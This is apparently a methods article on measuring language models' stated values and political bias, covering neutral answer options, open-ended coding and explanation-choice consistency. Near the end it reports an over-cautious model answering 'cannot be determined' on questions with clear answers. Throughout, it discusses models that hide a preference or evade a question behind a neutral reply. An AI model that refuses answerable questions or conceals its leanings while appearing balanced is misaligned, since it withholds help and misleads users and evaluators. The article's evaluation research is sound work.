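However, a consistent rule for breaking ties would pass both tests. Suppose a model regards all lives as equally valuable but has to choose between two countries, and always chooses the poorer one because it assumes people there have less help. Its answers would not change with the order of the options and would contain no cycles. An evaluator could easily mistake that rule for a belief that some lives are worth more.

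Comparing unequal numbers of lives can separate the two explanations, because a tie-breaking rule should stop mattering once one option saves more people. This is the strongest point in favour of Mazeika and colleagues, who estimated how many lives in one country the model treated as equivalent to one life in another by fitting curves in which utility depends on the logarithm of the number saved. Khan and colleagues compared one life with one life and averaged the ratings, and they acknowledge that they did not calculate these exchange rates. Their experiment shows that GPT-4o did not volunteer a preference between single lives, but not whether it would have saved one Pakistani life over two American lives or chosen "No preference" there as well.

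The unanimous "No preference" is also ambiguous. GPT-4o may have had no preference, or it may have learned in training that this is the acceptable answer. Both studies examined GPT-4o, which is now several generations old, but the same ambiguity would arise with a newer model.

Khan and colleagues' other experiments suggest that a missing midpoint doesn't always have such a large effect. They had five models judge cover letters rewritten to express contrasting cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. The average ratings on four-, five- and six-point scales typically differed from their overall mean by 0.03 to 0.09, on a range from 0 to 1. Those differences were statistically significant for five of the six cultural dimensions. Asking for two or three sentences of reasoning before the rating seemed to matter more on most dimensions, though they measured that effect slightly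 differently. In opinion surveys, reversing the answer scale or asking for an option's text instead of its number often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

### How discarded neutral answers change a correlation

Mahajan and colleagues gave 24 models extra answer options while testing whether the values a model endorses in the abstract match the ones it acts on. For stated preferences, the models compared every pair of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, under five wordings. For revealed preferences, they chose between two actions that favoured different values in each of 3,000 dilemmas, such as one involving an AI system monitoring a clinical trial. When "equal" and "depends" were available, models gave one of these neutral replies in 48.2% to 100% of the stated-value comparisons. They also favoured different neutral replies, with Qwen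 3 8B mostly choosing "depends" and Gemma 3 4B choosing "equal" about 70% of the time.

Mahajan and colleagues then ranked the 16 values twice for each model, once from its stated preferences and once from the dilemmas, and calculated the rank correlation. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Stated values | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
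|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral replies allowed | Forced | Markedly higher overall; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral replies allowed | Neutral replies allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The apparent link between capability and how well the rankings matched also depended on the format. Among the 16 models with a published capability score, more capable models had better-matched rankings when only the stated questions allowed neutral replies (a correlation of 0.58). There was no clear relationship in the other two set-ups.

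Part of this pattern comes from the scoring. Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of both rankings because including them would have produced many ties. For the stated values, they ranked each value by the share of its remaining comparisons that it won. Leaving out neutral answers probably helps when only the stated questions allow them. If a model barely distinguishes privacy from truthfulness, small changes in wording may decide its forced answer, so letting it reply neutrally and dropping that comparison removes noise. But the correlation of 0.7 then describes only the comparisons in which the model chose a value, so it doesn't show that Llama 3.1 405B had a firm ranking of all 16 values.

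Leaving out neutral answers can also distort a ranking, because the ranking then depends partly on which comparisons the model gave neutral answers to. Suppose a model gives decisive answers about privacy only when the alternative is one of the three least important values, and privacy wins every time. Privacy then scores 100%. If truthfulness wins 12 of 15 decisive comparisons, including some against important values, it scores 80% and ranks lower.

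When neutral replies are very common, too few decisive answers remain to support a ranking. Each value appears in 150 stated questions (15 partners, two orders and five wordings), so a neutrality rate of 98% would leave only about three decisive answers per value. Mahajan and colleagues would still include such a model in the correlations, because they excluded only models with neutrality rates above 99%. Correlations between two unrelated rankings of 16 items vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.26, so a result of −0.3 would not be unusual by chance. The low correlations in the last row are therefore weak evidence that models act against the values they endorse. Mahajan and colleagues call the correlation unreliable when neutral replies are this common, and recommend measures that account for neutral answers instead of discarding them. One simple option would be to count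 "equal" as half a win for each value and report "depends" separately.

They also tested whether a model would follow its own stated ranking if they put that ranking in its instructions. The results were inconsistent, and the match got worse for the Claude models. So even a ranking built only from decisive answers did not reliably describe how a model would choose, or at least the model could not readily apply it.

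### Leans that survive a neutral option

Some models still favour the same side when they are allowed not to answer. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, studied social bias by having models choose between two groups or between a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped sentence. They then added "Prefer not to answer" as a third option. They measured bias as the gap between how often a model favoured each side, averaged over both orders of the options. The gap ranges from 0, for an even split, to 100 points, when the model always favoured the same side.

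They report that the neutral option rarely changed the gap by more than 5 percentage points. Their detailed results for gender are less uniform. They cover ten models on five benchmarks, and the gap changed by at least 5 points in 23 of the 50 combinations:

| Benchmark | What the model had to decide | Neutral answers, lowest to highest | Models whose gap changed by 5 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
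| StereoSet | Which sentence is more unusual | 0.4% to 19.6% | 1 of 10 |
| RedditBias | Which sentence is more unusual | 0.5% to 43.6% | 4 of 10 |
| DecodingTrust-Toxicity | Who is more likely to have written a toxic sentence | 0% to 84.0% | 3 of 10 |
| DiscrimEvalGen | Who should receive an advantage | 38.4% to 98.0% | 6 of 10 |
| BBQ | Who fits a description, when the text gives no evidence | 80.5% to 99.7% | 9 of 10 |

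The toxicity questions give the clearest support for Marcuzzi and colleagues. Llama 4 Scout never chose the neutral option, and its gap was over 99 points whether or not that option was offered, because it almost always attributed the toxic sentence to a man, so the forced format did not create that lean. The lean may still reflect a belief about who writes most toxic messages rather than a preference between men and women, since the model was asked what is likely. The sentence benchmarks raise a similar issue, because there the model is asked what is unusual.

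The results are harder to interpret where models often chose the neutral option. On BBQ, all nine of the larger changes reduced the gap. But Marcuzzi and colleagues scored an item as an even split if every reply to it was neutral, which pulls the average gap towards zero even if the model's other answers are as lopsided as before. Their scoring can also widen the gap, because a version of a question that gets 24 neutral replies and one that follows the stereotype counts as fully stereotyped. Readers need the neutrality rate and the number of decisive answers to interpret a change in the gap.

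The neutral answers on BBQ also aren't necessarily evasive. In the original benchmark, "not enough information" is the correct answer because the text doesn't say which person fits the description. Without that option here, a model might reasonably have chosen "Prefer not to answer" instead. Even so, Marcuzzi and colleagues are right that a high neutrality rate doesn't show that a model is fair. On BBQ and DiscrimEvalGen, the models' rankings by how often they chose the neutral option were almost unrelated to their rankings by gap.

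Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, give a practical reason for forcing a choice. They presented 25 models with 2,262 requests for advice, such as whether a frightened manager should admit their fear to the team. Each model wrote a short free-text reply that had to recommend exactly one of two actions. In early trials without that instruction, most models' replies often presented both options as possible. Taubenfeld and colleagues read such replies by hand and found that many still contained an underlying inclination that a user could draw out.

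When the models had to choose on requests where people split about evenly, a model's 20 sampled replies agreed with each other more than 91% of the time on average. The temperature was 1, so the agreement did not come from greedy decoding, which can turn a slight lean into a unanimous answer. This is good evidence that a model's forced recommendations can be stable when its unforced ones are vague, but it doesn't show why. All 20 replies answered the same text, so a habit of choosing whichever action the user mentioned last would also have produced agreement.

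Taubenfeld and colleagues say their instruction represents a user who insists on a clear recommendation. The forced answer is appropriate for predicting what that user will hear, but it would be misleading as an account of what the model says when nobody insists. The human raters, unlike the models, could answer "about the same", and did so in 7% of their ratings. Excluding those ratings left the main conclusions unchanged.

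### What an extra option can cost

An extra option can also draw a model away from correct answers. *MuSeToM* tested this with stories about characters who receive new evidence. In one story from the benchmark, a barista called Noor believes that a pitcher contains oat milk, then notices a nearby carton labelled "Almond Milk". The label doesn't show what is in the pitcher, so the correct answer is that her belief did not change. In other stories, the new evidence is strong enough to change the character's mind.

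Four models answered 90 such questions with two options, and again with a third for insufficient information. The table shows how often they gave each answer under the benchmark's original wording:

| Evidence in the story | Model's answer | Two options | Three options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Belief changed (correct) | 76.7% | 59.2% |
| Relevant but insufficient | Belief changed (wrong) | 41.7% | 35.0% |
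| Relevant but insufficient | Belief did not change (correct) | 58.3% | 26.7% |
| Relevant but insufficient | Cannot determine | – | 38.3% |

The extra option reduced wrong "changed" answers by 6.7 percentage points, but correct ones by 17.5. It also reduced correct "did not change" answers far more than wrong ones. When the evidence was insufficient and the models still committed to an answer, they were wrong 57% of the time, up from 42%. The fall in wrong "changed" answers, taken alone, would make the option seem more useful than it was.

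The loss of correct answers depended on the wording. The original question asked whether the event caused the character to change their belief. With a more neutral question about whether the belief had changed, correct "changed" answers fell only from 70.8% to 66.7%, and wrong ones from 33.3% to 27.5%. The experiment was small, and it reshuffled the answer order separately for each format, which may account for some of the differences. "Cannot determine" can also be a reasonable answer, since the experiment deliberately took half of its insufficient-evidence cases from those where human annotators had disagreed.

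An evaluator can check for this problem by including questions with clear answers. If a model chooses the neutral option on those too, its neutrality rate on the difficult questions partly reflects a general tendency to choose that option.

### Telling indifference from evasion

Making one option better, which tests for indifference, can also help to expose evasion. In the dispute over country and the value of a life, an evaluator could compare one person from one country with two from another, with and without "no preference". The table shows what to expect in four cases, assuming that the single person comes from whichever country the model might favour:

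| What lies behind "no preference" | Forced choice, one against one | Forced choice, one against two | "No preference" available, one against two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives count equally | Even split once the order is swapped | Two lives | Two lives |
| Lives count equally, with a rule for breaking ties | Same country each time | Two lives | Two lives |
| One country's lives count more than twice as much, but the model avoids saying so | Favoured country | One life | "No preference" |
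| Lives count equally, but the model avoids the subject | Even split once the order is swapped | Two lives | "No preference" |

Using several ratios, such as one life against two, five and twenty, would show how strong any hidden preference is. A model that still answers "no preference" at one against twenty may be avoiding the subject or applying a principle against weighing lives by number, but it is not behaving as if the options were equally good. Asking a similar question about something less sensitive, such as saving one or twenty library books, can show whether the neutral answers are specific to questions about lives.

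Offering both "equal" and "prefer not to answer" can also help distinguish indifference from evasion. An indifferent model has a reason to choose "equal", while one that is evading the question may choose either. A model that keeps answering "it depends" after the evaluator has supplied the missing fact may also be evading the question.

A model's claim to be indifferent is not enough to show that it is. When models said they were choosing at random, Marcuzzi and colleagues checked whether they picked the same target after the two options changed places. Random choices would match about 50% of the time, and always picking the same letter would give 0%. The figure was above 55% in 45 of 50 combinations of model and benchmark, so the supposedly random choices usually followed the content of the options. Because this analysis relied on keywords to find claims of randomness, Marcuzzi and colleagues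 also told the models outright to answer at random. On StereoSet, this instruction almost eliminated the gap for gpt-oss-120b, which fell from 65.2 points to 2.8, but the gap for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs stayed at 62.8.

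## Asking the same question without fixed options

A neutral option still restricts a model to replies that the evaluator thought of in advance. An open-ended question lets the model answer in free text, so it can argue both sides, attach conditions, or make a case and then decline to endorse it. The evaluator then has to decide what position, if any, each reply expresses. Most of the evidence on how much the question format matters comes from tests of political bias, in which the same model can look heavily slanted or almost perfectly balanced depending on what the evaluator tells it to write.

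### What happened when researchers stopped forcing the answer

The Political Compass Test is an online quiz with 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose one of four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The quiz places them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. In 2023, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticised its use on language models. Willison's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* reports their finding that an open-ended question was far more likely to draw an unbiased answer than the quiz's fixed options were.

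In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested the problem systematically. They found 12 earlier papers that had given the quiz to language models, ten of which used prompts meant to make the model pick an option. Some of the researchers believed that this brought out a model's true leanings. Röttger and colleagues replied that if a model takes a side only under pressure, that side is a poor basis for conclusions about the model.

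They put the propositions to ten models at temperature zero: three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Mistral 7B, Zephyr 7B, and two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. At first they listed the four options without telling the models to pick one. Zephyr and three of the GPT models never picked an option, and the fourth GPT model did so once. Even the most compliant model, a version of Mistral, gave no usable answer to about a quarter of the propositions.

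Röttger and colleagues then read 100 of the unusable replies. Only 6 were refusals, while 63 argued both sides and 22 argued for one side. In 95 of the 100, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, so at least 17 of the 22 one-sided replies included this disclaimer. Counting only the chosen options would have missed both the one-sided arguments and the balanced ones.

Models varied widely in whether they obeyed orders to pick an option. The mildest order was to answer only with the label, and the most extreme added that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. Both GPT-4 versions ignored nearly all of these orders, while one version of Mistral always obeyed. The Llama 2 models obeyed the plain orders but stopped when the prompt threatened harm. Someone comparing forced answers can therefore mistake differences in obedience for differences in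 political leaning.

Röttger and colleagues also tried ten wordings of the opening question on GPT-3.5 and Mistral, the two models that complied most often. One wording, for example, asked for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". Some of these changes moved a model's overall position further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same quiz in 2020, but both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter under every wording.

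Finally, they removed the options and had the same two models write blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts about each proposition. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral on 23. Neither model switched the other way on any proposition. About two thirds of the changes on economic propositions moved the models to the right, and most of the changes on social propositions moved them towards libertarian positions.

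Since every switch was towards disagreement, the cause may have little to do with politics. The models may tend to agree with a short statement when they only have to pick a label, or to disagree when they write at length. The direction of the political shift would then depend on which statements the quiz contains. The experiment also can't show how often the models would have stayed neutral in free text, because every writing prompt told them to take a clear stance.

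Researchers still use the quiz. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) concedes that fixed choices miss much of what an open-ended answer could express, but defends the quiz because earlier work found that models lean the same way on several questionnaires. That is a reasonable argument for trusting the overall direction of a result, but a weaker one for assuming that users will encounter the same leaning, particularly if the other questionnaires also force a choice.

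### Rewriting a fixed item as an open question

An evaluator who goes straight from a forced choice to an ordinary conversation changes several things at once. Intermediate versions make it possible to see which change affected the answer. Here is one way to open up a proposition from the quiz:

| Version | What the model receives | What this version newly allows |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | "The rich are too highly taxed", four options, and an order to pick one | – |
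| Options without the order | The same proposition and options | Declining to pick, or writing something else |
| Free text with a stance | An order to write a blog post that clearly agrees or disagrees | Reasons and qualifications |
| Free text without a stance | "What do you think of this proposition?" | Balanced and conditional answers |
| A user's question | "Should taxes on high earners go up, go down or stay the same?" | An answer that doesn't start from someone else's claim |

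Removing the options has less effect if other instructions still restrict the reply. A word limit may leave room for only one argument, and an instruction to write an essay may encourage the model to defend a thesis. The evaluator should remove these instructions too, preferably one at a time, unless they are part of the product being tested.

If the test keeps agree-or-disagree statements, each one needs an opposite, such as "the rich are taxed too little". A model that disagrees with both may simply tend to disagree. In one earlier study that Röttger and colleagues reviewed, GPT-3.5 looked substantially more centrist on a version of the quiz with negated statements.

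The evaluator should also use several wordings of each open question. Röttger and colleagues used ten, and even in free text GPT-3.5 contradicted itself across wordings on 13 propositions and Mistral on 10. (Questions with a correct answer need further care, because removing their options also removes clues to the answer.)

### Coding the replies

Coding means assigning each reply to a category under written rules. For contested questions, coders should record which sides a reply presents separately from which side it favours. The replies below are invented, and "left" here follows the usual American labelling:

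| Reply to "Should taxes on high earners rise?" | Sides presented | Side favoured | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes. The money would pay for public services." | Left | Left | One-sided |
| "It would pay for services but might discourage investment. On balance, yes." | Both | Left | Both sides, with a preference |
| "It would pay for services but might discourage investment. People weigh these differently." | Both | Neither | Balanced |
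| "Yes if the deficit is growing, otherwise no." | Both | Depends on the deficit | Conditional |
| "I can't discuss politics." | Neither | Neither | Refusal |

A scheme should record both the sides presented and the conclusion, because the second and third replies present the same sides, while the first and second reach the same conclusion even though the second gives the reader a reason to disagree. Disclaimers such as "I don't have personal opinions" should have their own column, since a model can add one to any of these replies.

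To check the rules, two people should code the same sample without seeing each other's labels or knowing which model wrote each reply. Their raw rate of agreement can be misleading when one category is very common, because coders would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa and the similar Fleiss' kappa correct for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two of Röttger and colleagues' team labelled 200 of the free-text replies and agreed on 195, or 97.5%. The final labels were 79% "disagree", 16% "agree" and 5% "neither". Coders who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree about 65% of the time, since 0.79² + 0.16² + 0.05² ≈ 0.65. Kappa is then about 0.93, close to the reported 93.1%. When the coders sorted the 100 unusable replies into four categories, they agreed on 82, and kappa fell to 66.2%.

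If a language model does most of the coding, the evaluator should compare its labels with the human coders' final labels. Röttger and colleagues used GPT-4, which matched the human labels on 99 of 100 Mistral replies and all 100 GPT-3.5 replies. That is excellent accuracy, although a program that always answered "disagree" would have scored 79%. The sample also contained only ten replies in the "neither" category, which gives little evidence of how well the classifier would recognise balance. An evaluator interested in balanced or conditional answers should include more of them in the sample and report the errors for each category.

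### The Washington Post's 30-word test

In June 2026 the Washington Post published a test of political bias in six chatbots, which replied in free text of up to 30 words. Its coders recorded whether each reply contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments, or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that the share of left-only replies was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Gab's Arya, 43% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for xAI's Grok 4.3 and 7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

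A later replication ran the test on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, then relaxed it in stages. The Post's system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the user's question) had set the word limit, asked for 9th-grade language, ruled out the first person, and told the model not to give "the essay" a title. The replication first removed the word limit, then the whole system prompt, and finally the questions its author considered fringe. A question stayed in the test only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one.

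| Version of the test | What changed | GPT-5.5, left-only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Post's results | – | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Replication with the Post's instructions | New replies | Similar to the Post's | 38.0% |
| Without the word limit | Format | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any system prompt | Format | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Without fringe questions as well | Questions | 15.8% | 0% |

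The two format changes account for most of the fall. Together they lowered GPT-5.5's share by 46 percentage points from the Post's figure, and the change of questions lowered it by another 18. For Claude Opus 4.8, the format changes lowered the share by about 29 points from the replication's own starting figure, and the change of questions lowered it by another 9. Removing the questions first could give different amounts, since the effect of a word limit may depend on the question.

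Only the first two steps are evidence of an elicitation artefact, because they use the same questions and models. The last step excludes some questions, which changes what the test measures. One of the excluded questions was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. A model that argues only against this may be expressing a firm view that most Republicans share, and its reply would not be a sign of left-wing bias in any format.

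This last effect is clearer in counts than in percentages. The percentages are consistent with five replies to each of 30 questions, 19 of which stayed in the test. If so, GPT-5.5 gave left-only answers in 36 of its 55 replies to the excluded questions (65%) and 15 of its 95 replies to the rest (16%). All 14 of Claude Opus 4.8's left-only replies were to excluded questions. The exclusion rule is therefore important. A threshold of 30% is reasonable, but 20% or 40% might have kept a different set of questions, so an evaluator should choose the threshold before looking at the replies.

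The word limit also left room for two-sided answers. The Decoder reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its replies, and it was the only model to offer an argument for military expansion. The Post's test therefore measured a real difference in what the models leave out when they have little room. This matters to people who read very short answers. The 80% figure is misleading only as a description of GPT-5.5's ordinary, longer replies.

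It is less clear why the rest of the system prompt mattered so much. The replication's author removed its sentences one by one and found that the sentence about the essay's title seemed to have more influence than the one about reading level, although the difference was within the margin of error. The word "essay" may have led the models to argue a case. If so, a single word in an instruction unrelated to politics may have affected the measured bias.

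### When both sides appear but one side wins

The replication does not show that GPT-5.5 is neutral. A model could mention arguments from both sides every time and still favour the left-wing policy whenever it has to choose between two. Such a model would appear perfectly balanced under the Post's three categories, and under any test that only checks whether both sides appear. For someone who asks the model what to do, its choice may matter more than the arguments that precede it.

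The replication's author took this seriously and had two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, score the replies again under stricter rules. One rule looked for any preference for the left-leaning arguments. Another judged the overall political position of the reply from its evidence, framing, concessions and conclusion. The figures below appear to describe the replies without any system prompt and without the fringe questions:

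| How the graders counted a reply as left-leaning | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| It contained only left-leaning arguments | 15.8% | 0% |
| It favoured the left and gave right-leaning arguments no substantive treatment | 21.1% | 0% |
| Its overall position was at least somewhat left of centre | 67.4% | 15.8% |
| It showed any preference for the left-leaning side | 72.6% | 29.5% |

For GPT-5.5, the choice of rule matters about as much as the changes of format and questions did. The same replies give a headline figure of 16% or 73%, depending on the rule. The higher figure includes many mild preferences, and the graders placed only 10.5% of GPT-5.5's replies solidly on the left. Still, most of its replies leaned the same way when nothing in the prompt limited their length or demanded a side. The forced format therefore exaggerated how one-sided its answers were, but did not cause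 them to lean that way.

These stricter scores also need more judgement than the Post's categories. GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced 178 of the Post's 180 labels, and the replication's author, without seeing the model's scores, agreed with it on all 30 replies in a small sample. Most of the disagreements between the two grading models were about replies that mentioned right-leaning ideas but gave them little weight, which Claude Fable 5 was more willing to count as presenting both sides. Grading these replies means deciding whether the other side got fair treatment or only a superficial mention. Two models can also agree because they share a mistaken idea of where the political centre lies.

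Human readers from different parties provide a check on that. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall collected replies to 30 political questions from 24 models and had Americans compare the replies in pairs. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the researchers wanted replies like those ordinary users see. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 ratings from 10,007 people. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. They saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted and Google's Gemini models as the most neutral. The two companies' newer models ranked the same way in the Post's test.

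This agreement makes it hard to attribute the whole leaning to forced answers or to the graders' own politics. However, people rated how slanted a reply seemed, and a reply may seem slanted when the evidence favours one side. A short instruction to be neutral reduced the slant people perceived, particularly among Republicans, so the leaning was partly a default that a user or a company could change.

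### How developers test for even-handedness

OpenAI and Anthropic now publish evaluations of political bias that use open-ended prompts. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) explains that multiple-choice tests such as the Political Compass cover little of what people do with ChatGPT and miss forms of bias that appear only in longer replies, such as selective emphasis. OpenAI wrote roughly 500 prompts on 100 topics. The five versions for each topic range from a question in charged liberal language, through a neutral one, to one in charged conservative language.

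The GPT-5 thinking model scores each reply from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without good reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 overall, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Bias was low on neutral prompts and moderate on emotionally charged ones, and charged liberal prompts had the largest effect. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote scored above zero, so a small positive score may reflect strict grading.

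OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. This figure can't be compared with the Post's 80%, because most ChatGPT conversations aren't about politics. If, for example, one reply in 200 were political, a rate of 0.01% across all replies would mean that 2% of the political ones were biased.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares how a model treats requests from opposing political sides. For example, the model may be asked to write a persuasive essay for a Democratic policy and another for the Republican alternative. The test has 1,350 such pairs, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two replies are equally helpful and well argued, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the model refused. Comparing the replies reveals bias that can't be seen in either one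 alone, such as when the model writes three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other.

| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic ran its own models with their public system prompt, which asks for even-handedness, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt. It acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably affect the results.

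The choice of grader had a smaller effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on even-handedness for 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. The two models' verdicts differed most on Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that, in those cases, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply only said the issue was complex and did not do what the user had asked, whereas Claude marked such pairs down. A grader that accepts vague replies as balanced would reward a model for avoiding the question.

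Anthropic ran the same evaluation on Claude Opus 4.8, the model in the Post's test. Opus 4.8 showed a high level of even-handedness, similar to Opus 4.7, but mentioned opposing views more often and refused less often. This is compatible with the Post's figure of 43.3%, because Anthropic measured whether the model serves both sides equally well, while the Post measured whether a 30-word answer includes both sides.

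Neither developer's evaluation directly addresses the objection that a balanced model may still favour one side when it must choose. OpenAI's grader penalises a model for presenting political opinions as its own, so a model that has a preference can score well by not stating it. Anthropic has trained Claude to answer so that nobody could identify it as liberal or conservative. Success on these tests is good evidence that such training changes what users read.

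A model trained to be cautious can also be cautious on questions that have clear answers. On BBQ questions where the text makes clear which person fits the description, Claude Opus 4.8 was right only 72.1% of the time. About 97% of its errors were replies that the answer could not be determined.

### Matching the format to the use

The right format depends on what the model's users, or the software around it, will do with the answer:

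| Use | Suitable format | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a political dispute | An ordinary question, with no length limit and the product's own system prompt | Sides presented, side favoured, and how well the reply argues each |
| One- or two-sentence summaries | Free text with the product's real length limit | What the model leaves out, and for which side |
| Writing speeches or essays on request | Matching requests from opposing sides | Differences in quality, caveats and refusals |
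| Recommending one policy or party | An open question, followed by a request for a single choice | The choice, and whether it consistently favours one side |
| Software that must select an action or label | The same fixed options that the software uses | The choice under different orders and wordings |

By this standard, the Post's format would suit a voice assistant that answers in a sentence or two, and the replication's format would suit someone reading full answers in a chat window. Röttger and colleagues similarly advise evaluators to imitate likely uses, test several wordings, and limit their claims to the setting they tested.

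Forced choices are the natural test for voting advice, because the voter must choose one party or candidate. In the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026), Stephanie Brandl describes a study of popular models based on a candidate test from Denmark's 2022 general election. All the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties when asked whom to vote for. A balanced summary of every party's programme would not make up for that if users followed the recommendation. Evaluators should also vary the user's stated political views and check whether the recommended party changes with them.

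## Comparing a model's explanation with the option it picks

Open-ended questions let a model answer without choosing an option, but many evaluators also need a choice. If they collect an explanation for each choice, they can check whether the two agree. A model might pick A but argue for B, or give equally good reasons for both. In either case, the letter alone would be a poor summary of its response.

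### Cross-tabulating choices and explanations

The evaluator collects a choice and an explanation for every item. Coders then read each explanation and record which option it supports, or that it is balanced, without seeing the choice. The evaluator should first delete sentences such as "so the answer is B", because a coder who knows the choice may read the explanation as a case for it. The last step is to count each combination. These illustrative figures are for 200 items:

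| | Explanation supports A | Explanation supports B | Explanation is balanced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model picks A | 84 | 8 | 38 | 130 |
| Model picks B | 12 | 36 | 22 | 70 |
| Total | 96 | 44 | 60 | 200 |

The explanation supports the choice on 120 items, supports the other option on 20 (10%), and is balanced on 60 (30%). The balanced explanations show an ambivalence that the choice alone doesn't reveal. In the full table, 12 of 48 one-sided explanations contradict the choice when the model picks B, compared with 8 of 92 when it picks A. A bias toward answering B could cause this difference, and swapping the labels would test for it.

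With 200 items, the true contradiction rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 15% because of sampling error alone. If coders misread only 6 of the 120 supporting explanations as contradictions, the count rises from 20 to 26, so a second person should read every apparent contradiction.

The coding rules need to define "balanced". *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) lists several faults in explanations of subjective choices. One is dismissing a drawback as minor without giving a reason. Coders should record this as support for the chosen option. Another is arguing against an option, or staying neutral, and then abruptly choosing it. This category combines contradiction and ambivalence, which the table above separates.

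If the questions have correct answers, an evaluator can also mark the explanations. *Rethinking MCQ Benchmarks* required 21 models to pick the right option and justify their verdict on every option, and scores fell by 10 to 45 percentage points. Some of the drop was inevitable, because a second requirement can only lower a score. A model may also know an answer but explain it badly, so a lost point doesn't necessarily mean the model guessed.

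### Choosing first, explaining first, or using separate runs

The order of the choice and the explanation determines what their agreement means:

| Design | What the model sees | How to interpret the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Choice first | Its own choice, while it explains | The choice stays close to the original test's, but the explanation may only defend it |
| Explanation first | Its own explanation, while it chooses | The explanation can affect the choice, so the choice may differ from the original test's |
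| Separate runs | Neither response, while it writes the other | Neither can influence the other, but they may differ through ordinary variation between runs |

Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, measured how much the order matters. They had three models answer as American residents with a given political party and housing situation, and asked whether they supported affordable housing at different distances from home. Each model answered 90 matched sets of prompts with a choice only, with a choice followed by a brief explanation, and with the explanation first. The table shows how often the choices matched those from the choice-only version:

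| Model | Choice first | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 96.4% | 79.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 79.4% | 70.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 64.7% |

The temperature was 0.7, so some choices would have changed anyway. The choice-first column gives a rough idea of how many, since an explanation written after a choice can't alter it. Compared with that baseline, explaining first changed many of Gemma's choices but comparatively few of Phi-4's. Phi-4's changes also nearly cancelled out, with 15.3% of its choices becoming less supportive and 14.4% more supportive, so its average score hardly changed.

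The order also affected the explanations. Phi-4 mentioned uncertainty 27 percentage points more often when it explained before choosing. An evaluator who asks for explanations only after the choice might therefore miss doubts the model would otherwise have expressed. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) found that balanced reasoning was rare when prompts demanded a yes or no, at 0% to 11% across topics and models. On matters of opinion, the explanations tended to include arguments for the answer and omit opposing ones. A one-sided explanation from such a prompt is weak evidence that the model had no doubts.

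Asking for an explanation affects some models' choices less than others'. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) asked models to make risky choices with no explanation, with a one-sentence explanation, and with full mathematical working. Choices stayed stable for models including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, but shifted for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is therefore worth also running a choice-only version to check whether asking for an explanation changed the result.

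### When the first token and the written answer disagree

Before comparing a model's explanation with its choice, an evaluator has to establish what the choice was. Many tests record the option label with the highest first-token probability and ignore the written reply. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma et al., 2024) compared this label with the answer in the text for six models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, using greedy decoding and 414 opinion questions from US surveys in ten option orders. The two methods gave different answers 66.2% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter one.

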